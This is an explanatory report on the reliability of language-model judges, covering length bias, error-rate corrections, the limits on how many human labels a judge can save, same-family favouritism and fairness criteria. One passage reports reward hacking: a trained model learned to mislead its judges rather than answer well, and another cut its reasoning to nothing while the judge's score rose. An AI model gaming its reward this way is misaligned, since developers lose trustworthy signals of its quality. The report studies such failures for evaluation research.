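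A bias towards short answers makes a judge more accurate on RewardBench than ignoring length would. Developers who choose judges by their RewardBench scores may therefore be selecting for that bias. This does not establish that the benchmark caused newer judges to penalize padding.

Chen and colleagues also trained a simple predictor that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting. It matched 62.4 percent of RewardBench labels and 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench, where guessing would match 50 percent. They could not determine how much the MT-Bench votes reflect a preference for length itself. On RM-Bench, which presents each pair in several styles, the predictor matched only 54.7 percent, so a high score there is harder to get from style alone.

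### Checkable labels and preference labels

Whether a maths answer is labelled correct doesn't depend on a rater's taste. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used such labels to test five reward models for length bias. For each school maths problem, they paired an incorrect answer with a correct answer of similar length, then with a padded correct answer nearly three times as long. A model without length bias should choose the correct answer equally often in both comparisons.

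An older reward model did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, did worse, choosing wrong answers they would otherwise have rejected. Both reactions are clearly errors here because padding doesn't change whether an answer is correct. When the judge compares two essays, however, a rater's dislike of padding could be part of what the label is supposed to measure.

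Preference and correctness can conflict. In the clinical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred answers were systematically longer, and preference was negatively associated with scores on safety-critical criteria.

Checkable labels cover correctness but not clarity or tone. A judge evaluated against them can also still use a cue that correlates with correctness, such as a label saying that the answer came from a stronger model.

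We do not yet know whether invariance learned on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended judging. A judge might learn a general habit of disregarding a cue, or it might learn to solve the problem and ignore the cue because it already has the answer. The second skill would not help it compare two essays. Earlier experiments do not settle this because Wang and colleagues tested their independence training only on questions with known answers.

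Fein and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They compared a reward model's internal activations on padded and concise maths answers, found the direction that separated the two, and removed it. They report that this kind of correction also worked on data unlike the examples used to build it, without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. But they edited models that were already trained, so the result does not show what a judge would learn from training on maths.

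One could test this directly by training a judge on maths or code, then adding or moving the cue in open-ended pairs and counting the changed verdicts. This would not require preference labels. Accuracy against such labels could be misleading: in the example at the start of this section, a judge's accuracy would drop from 86 to 80 percent if it stopped favouring length.

### When the judge supplies the reward

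Agreement with labels on a fixed test is an even weaker guide to a judge's reliability when developers use its scores to train another model, because during training that model keeps producing answers unlike those in the test.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took their reference labels from a strong model, gpt-oss-120b. They trained smaller judges to match its scores, some with written reasoning and some without, and then used them to train other models. On the fixed test, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed slightly more with the reference (87.8 out of a perfect 100) than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning (85.9).

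Models trained with the non-reasoning judges scored higher and higher with those judges, but their scores from the reference model eventually fell. Models trained with the reasoning judges scored highly with both those judges and the reference model. But when the researchers read the output of the most successful one, they found that it had learned to mislead the judges instead of answering the requests well. It also did well on a public benchmark that used a different judge. The reference model, which supplied the labels, had the same weakness, so even agreement with it did not reveal the problem.

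*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports a milder version. After training against the judge, the model wrapped short extracted answers in full sentences, which added a median of 9 to 17 tokens and made the answers less precise. In some cross-lingual tasks, it lost the answer itself. The judge also had no access to the model's hidden reasoning. When the developers rewarded the shortest reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score rose.

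## Can an accurate judge still treat the systems it compares unequally?

A judge can be right 88 percent of the time and still report a 10-point gap between two equally good systems, because overall accuracy does not show how its errors are divided between the systems. Developers can correct the scores, but they need human labels for every system to do so, and using a judge reduces the number of labels they need by less than its accuracy suggests.

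### Equal systems, unequal scores

Suppose systems A and B answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. A judge reads one answer at a time and accepts or rejects it:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 57 of 60 (95%) | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 40 (20%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Score the judge reports | 65 | 55 |
| Correct verdicts | 89 | 87 |

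The judge gives 176 correct verdicts out of 200, or 88 percent. Its accuracy on the two systems differs by only 2 points, so checking each separately would reveal little. The direction of the errors matters more. With A, the judge wrongly accepts 8 answers and wrongly rejects 3, which adds 5 points to A's score. With B, it wrongly accepts 4 and wrongly rejects 9, which takes 5 points off B's score.

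Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge whose verdicts are right on a share r of a system's answers can misstate that system's score by as much as 1 − r in either direction. For a judge that is 88 percent accurate, that is 12 points. A system with 60 right answers out of 100 would score 72 if all 12 errors were wrong acceptances and 48 if they were all wrong rejections. To guarantee the right order for two systems that are 2 points apart, the judge would need to be more than 99 percent accurate on both. *The Progress Illusion* (2025) reports that real judges' correlation with human judgements is low when the systems perform similarly.

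In the example, the judge may be more lenient with A because it responds to a label or a familiar style, or because A's wrong answers are harder to detect. Researchers can correct the score without knowing the cause.

### Correcting each system's score

Let T be the share of a system's right answers that the judge accepts, F the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts, and θ the share of its answers that really are right. The judge then reports

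reported rate = θT + (1 − θ)F

Solving for θ gives

θ = (reported rate − F) / (T − F)

For A, this is (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.45 / 0.75, or 60 percent. For B, it is (0.55 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10), which is also 60 percent. Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language-model judges.

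The two rates have to come from labels on the system being scored. A developer who pooled the labels from A and B would estimate T at 90 percent and F at 15 percent for both. The same formula would then give A 67 percent and B 53 percent, widening the false gap from 10 points to 13.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case in real data. Two judges marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows the estimates of that difference in points, with 95 percent intervals for the method that gave the widest intervals.

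| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Qwen had a false lead of about 12 points in the raw verdicts, and the shared correction increased it to 33 with one judge and 22 with the other. Using separate rates for each model removed most of the bias but left intervals too wide to use, because the correction divides by T − F, the difference between how often a judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. On Gemma's answers, this difference was only 9 percentage points for one judge and 18 for the other, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error in the estimates.

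PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, works better with a poor judge. It starts from the share of right answers in the human-labelled sample, then adjusts that figure using the judge's verdicts on the other answers. The less informative the judge, the smaller the adjustment. In the biology test it put the right system ahead but overstated the lead by 9 to 10 points. Fiedler recommends that developers publish T − F for every system they compare, and weaken their claims when T − F is low or differs between systems.

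Shared rates worked better in AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, by a group at the National University of Singapore. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, and the same models then judged all the feedback. They accepted over 96 percent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy looked high because most feedback was valid. The researchers estimated each judge's error rates from human labels for five of the models, which took about 200 hours of work. Correcting for these rates reduced the maximum error to 1.2 percent, compared with 14.8 percent for a majority vote. A simpler rule, which rejected feedback whenever at least 4 of the 14 judges did, had a maximum error of 2.8 percent.

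The Singapore judges were lenient with everyone, which may be why error rates learned on some systems carried over to others. In the biology test, however, the judges' reliability depended on which system they were marking. Only labels for each system can show which situation applies, so developers cannot safely skip them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead proposes an estimate that includes the judge's error rates and can let them vary between kinds of output.

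### The cost in human labels

Estimates of T and F from a limited number of labels are uncertain, and this makes the corrected score uncertain too. If the judge marks a very large number of answers, the formula in Lee and colleagues for the variance of the corrected score reduces to

variance = [(1 − θ)² · F(1 − F) / m₀ + θ² · T(1 − T) / m₁] / (T − F)²

Here m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the labelled sample. If people label 200 random answers from each system in the example, and about 120 are right and 80 wrong, the 95 percent interval is about ±5.6 points for A and ±6.2 for B. The same 200 labels without a judge would give ±6.8, so the judge's thousands of verdicts reduce the margin of error by only about 1.2 points for A and 0.6 for B.

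The gap between A and B is less certain than either score. After 400 labels, its interval is still about ±8.4 points. Because intervals shrink with the square root of the number of labels, narrowing it to ±2 points would take about 7,000 labels.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena. They ranked six older models by estimated win rate and checked how often this ranking matched the one from the votes, over 100 random splits of the data. Except in the last row, they estimated the error rates from a tenth of the votes.

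| Judge | Exact ranking from raw verdicts | Exact ranking after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of the votes | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped a lot with two of the judges. With GPT-4.1, whose raw ranking was usually right, it did more harm than good until the researchers quadrupled the share of labelled votes. A correction removes bias but adds noise, so with few labels it can make a good ranking worse.

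Lee and colleagues also worked out when the correction beats using the labels alone. If the judge recognises right and wrong answers equally well, it has to be correct on more than about 85 percent of each, and even then the correction is better only when the system's score is not too close to 0 or 100. On their main Chatbot Arena test, none of seven judges met these conditions, including Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4.1-mini met them on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons are easier.

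### Why a judge saves few labels on the best systems

The correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, which allows the labelled sample to contain a different share of right answers than the test does. But the labels also show directly how often the system is right, so a better formula could get more information from the same labels. Dorner and colleagues therefore asked how many labels the best possible method could save.

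They considered methods that are unbiased, meaning that their estimates are right on average, and that combine a random sample of human labels with any number of judge verdicts. The judge can multiply the value of each label by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. In the worked example, ρ² is 0.59 for A and 0.55 for B, so the maximum is about 2.5 for A and 2.2 for B. Two hundred labels for A could be worth nearly 500, but no number of extra verdicts would make them worth more.

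The main theorem shows that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the system's answers, so in that case the judge can at most double the value of the labels. This limit does not apply to the example, because its judge is 88 percent accurate and its systems are only 60 percent accurate.

Suppose the judge is still 88 percent accurate but now marks a system that gets 90 of 100 questions right. It might accept 81 of the 90 right answers and reject 7 of the 10 wrong ones. It would then have rejected 16 answers, 9 of them right, so most of its rejections would be mistakes. By the formula, ρ² falls to 0.24 and each label is worth only 1.3, about half of what it was worth with the weaker systems.

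This is a serious limit, because a newly released model is often better than any model available to judge it. In tests on MMLU, the maximum stayed below 2 except when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker system. It never reached 2 on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, and the maximum slightly exceeded 2 for one pair of models.

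The theorem does not depend on the age of the models, but it has exceptions. A judge may be far more accurate than the system it grades when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with a proof that software can verify. Dorner and colleagues also note that developers may have enough data to train a specialised judge for some tasks. Neither exception is guaranteed to apply to open-ended work.

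### Judges and systems from the same family

A judge may treat systems unequally because it shares an origin with some of them. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour systems from their own model family even when they never see their own answers, which separates family preference from self-preference.

The researchers used four open-weight model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 open-ended requests, which gave six pairs of answers per request. One judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts, and the researchers averaged the results of the two orders.

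The obvious way to measure family preference is to ask whether a judge gives its own family more support than it gives the others. By that measure, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge had none. But Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, and the measure followed the families' ability almost perfectly (r = 0.95). The researchers instead kept the answers fixed and compared the judges:

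| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

All four families received more support from their own judge, by 6.7 points on average. Yi's weak answers had hidden its bias. The effect barely changed when the researchers controlled for the families' ability, the length of the answers and their similarity in style.

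These controls came from the data or from the panel's own verdicts, so Awuni and colleagues also collected human labels. Two annotators agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, and 248 of those could be matched with verdicts from every judge. Adding the human label to the statistical model barely changed the family effect, which was 0.37 log-odds before and 0.38 after. The labels are noisy, so they cannot rule out small differences in quality.

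Familiarity may explain much of the effect. On average, judges gave each word fragment in their own family's text about twice the probability that they gave fragments in other families' text. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61 percent. However, a third factor could make the same text both more predictable and more appealing to the judge, so this does not prove that familiarity causes the preference.

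The figures also depend heavily on position bias. Judges changed their winner on 55.4 percent of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, and the Gemma judge did so on 78.8 percent. Those pairs count as draws, which dilutes any family preference. The effect was 21.1 points on the pairs where the verdict held, but these are a selected group in which steadier judges have more weight.

This is only indirect evidence about accurate judges, because the panel matched the human labels on 57.1 percent of pairs (always choosing the most common label would have matched 42.1 percent) and all four families are old by December 2026 standards. The comparison also shows that judges differ but doesn't show which of them is right. Judges don't always give high scores to models from their own family, either. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 underrated Gemma 3 almost as badly as Mistral Large did.

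Still, the choice of judges can change the result. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel balanced across model families with panels in which one judge came from the same family as one of the two systems. The outcome differed on 18.5 percent of pairs.

### Three criteria for equal treatment

Researchers in algorithmic fairness have studied the same problem in decisions about people. A bank that predicts who will repay a loan may be equally accurate for two groups but make different kinds of errors about them. If we treat systems A and B as the groups and their answers as the individuals, three criteria from that research apply to a judge.

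A judge has **equal error rates** when its chance of accepting a right answer (T) is the same for every system, and so is its chance of accepting a wrong answer (F). The judge in the worked example meets neither condition. When both hold, raw scores rank the systems correctly (provided T is larger than F), and the same correction works for every system.

**Calibration within groups** requires a judge's probabilities to be calibrated for each system separately, so that answers scored at 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time, whichever system wrote them. Likewise, accepted answers should be right equally often for both systems. In the worked example, 57 of A's 65 accepted answers are right (88 percent), compared with 51 of B's 55 (93 percent), so the judge's approval is better evidence for an answer from B.

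**Counterfactual fairness** concerns single cases. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a prediction about a person as fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. A judge meets this standard if its verdict would have been the same had the other system written the answer. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) stresses that this is a causal claim, which group statistics cannot establish. For example, a judge could favour A's name on short answers and B's on long ones, and still have equal error rates overall.

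Swapping labels on a fixed text tests only part of this criterion, because an author also shapes the text. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, but so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. The insurer overcharges that group even though it never looks at race. Hiding the authors' names from a judge can fail in the same way if the judge rewards a style that A happens to use more often.

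Applied strictly, however, the criterion is too demanding. If the weaker system had written the answer, the answer might have been wrong, and the verdict should then change. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that allow group membership to affect the prediction through some routes but not others. A suitable version for judges would let authorship affect the verdict through the answer's correctness, but not through the system's name or irrelevant features of style. Someone has to decide which features are irrelevant. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the same point about people, arguing that the result depends on which imagined world we choose to compare with the real one.

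### Why accurate prediction leads to calibration

*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) shows that training a predictor for accuracy alone pushes it towards calibration within groups more than towards the other criteria.

Suppose a judge scores each answer in a set as 70 percent likely to be right. Half the answers come from system A and half from system B, and 80 percent of A's and 60 percent of B's are right. Squared loss, a common measure of error for probabilities, is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Scoring every answer at 70 percent gives a loss of 0.21, while scoring A's at 80 percent and B's at 60 percent gives 0.20. The judge can therefore reduce its loss by becoming calibrated for each system, and training that minimises the loss will push it towards this if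 it can tell the systems apart.

Liu and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. With squared loss, the average calibration error within groups is at most

4 × √(excess loss)

where the excess loss is the difference between the predictor's loss and that of the best possible predictor that knows the group. An excess of 0.0001 guarantees an average error of no more than 4 percentage points. The guarantee weakens quickly as the excess grows. In the example, where the excess is 0.01, the formula allows an error of 40 points, although the actual error is 10.

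Experiments tested the result on two datasets about people, one of which had 48,842 records and was used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. As the training data grew, the model's calibration error within racial and gender groups shrank, but the difference in average scores between groups did not shrink among people with the same actual outcome. Leaving race and gender out of the input made calibration only slightly worse, because other features carried much of the same information.

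The theorem covers predictors with nearly the lowest possible loss, which is a stricter condition than giving mostly correct verdicts. The judge in the worked example is 88 percent accurate but not calibrated across systems. Most judges are also general models that were not trained to minimise loss on the systems they compare. The theorem applies best to a judge trained to give accurate probabilities on answers from those systems.

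### Calibration conflicts with equal error rates

A theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) explains why training for accuracy usually cannot satisfy both criteria. The paper responded to a dispute about a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Critics had found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its defenders answered that a given score meant the same risk for both groups, which could be true even if the critics were right.

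Consider a judge that gives every answer a score of either 80 or 20 percent and accepts those with 80. It is perfectly calibrated for two systems of different quality:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scored 80% | 80, of which 64 are right | 50, of which 40 are right |
| Answers scored 20% | 20, of which 4 are right | 50, of which 10 are right |
| Right answers in total | 68 | 50 |
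| Accuracy of the verdicts | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 of 32 (50%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Right answers rejected | 4 of 68 (6%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

The judge is equally accurate on both systems, and its scores mean the same thing for both. Yet it is two and a half times as likely to accept a wrong answer from A as one from B, and over three times as likely to reject a right answer from B as one from A.

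No cleverer scoring would avoid this. Kleinberg and colleagues state the conflict in terms of average scores. Suppose that right answers from both systems have the same average score x, and wrong answers from both have the same average score y. If the scores are calibrated, a system's average score must equal its share of right answers, θ:

θx + (1 − θ)y = θ

Rearranging gives

θ / (1 − θ) = y / (1 − x)

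The right side is the same for both systems, so the left side must be too, which means the systems are equally good. The only exception is a perfect judge, with x = 1 and y = 0, because the division is then undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if a judge nearly meets all the conditions, either the judge is nearly perfect or the systems are nearly equally good.

With only the scores in the table, the judge could equalise the error rates only by accepting or rejecting some answers at random, which would lower its average accuracy from 80 percent to at most about 73 percent.

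In the opening example, by contrast, both systems were right on 60 questions. The judge didn't have to make different errors about them, so a better judge could have met both criteria. The two criteria conflict only when the systems differ in quality, and most evaluations are meant to find out whether they do.

Which criterion matters more depends on how developers use the output. If they want to know how good each system is, they can average the calibrated scores instead of counting acceptances. In the table, the averages are 68 and 50 percent, which match the true figures, while counting acceptances gives 80 and 50 and exaggerates the gap from 18 points to 30. Averages don't help if each verdict has its own consequences. For example, a filter that blocks rejected answers would block a fifth of B's right answers and hardly any of A's.

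### May a judge use authorship as evidence?

A judge that knows who wrote an answer can often predict better whether it is right, as with the stronger-model label in the earlier example. In the 80-and-60-percent case, hiding the author adds 0.01 to the squared loss. Liu and colleagues show that this increase always equals the variance that knowing the group, here the author, would add to the best prediction. It is zero if the text already contains all the relevant information that the author's name would provide.

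Economists call the use of group membership as evidence about an individual statistical discrimination. In a 1972 model by Edmund Phelps, an employer cannot observe an applicant's ability directly, so he combines a test result with the average ability of the applicant's group. Even if he dislikes no one, he treats two people with the same test result differently when they come from groups with different averages, because the group average helps him predict ability.

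There is a reasonable case for letting a judge consider which system wrote an answer. Suppose someone can't check an answer themselves and needs at least 75 percent confidence to rely on it. If similar answers from system A are right 80 percent of the time and those from system B only 60 percent, they should use A's answer and look further before using B's. Without knowing the author, they would have 70 percent confidence in both, which is too low to use either. The moral objection to treating people as members of a group also doesn't automatically apply to software.

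But this judge would accept an answer from A and reject the same words from B, which counterfactual fairness forbids. Doing so also defeats the purpose of comparing the systems. Suppose B's developers release a new version that gets 80 percent of these answers right. A judge that still relies on B's record will score it at 60 percent and miss the improvement. If leaderboard results are then added to that record, B's old scores can keep its new ones low.

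A record can also be wrong from the start. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrests, even though some neighbourhoods have more arrests because they are policed more heavily. A model calibrated to those arrests would predict more crime where policing is heavier. Likewise, if earlier raters undervalued B's plain style, a judge calibrated to their labels will treat B's name as evidence of poor work.

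When comparing systems, it is better to use authorship in the correction, after the judge has marked each answer without knowing which system wrote it. The correction still treats A and B differently, but it bases the difference on checked answers from the versions being tested, and it adjusts only their totals, not the verdicts on individual answers.
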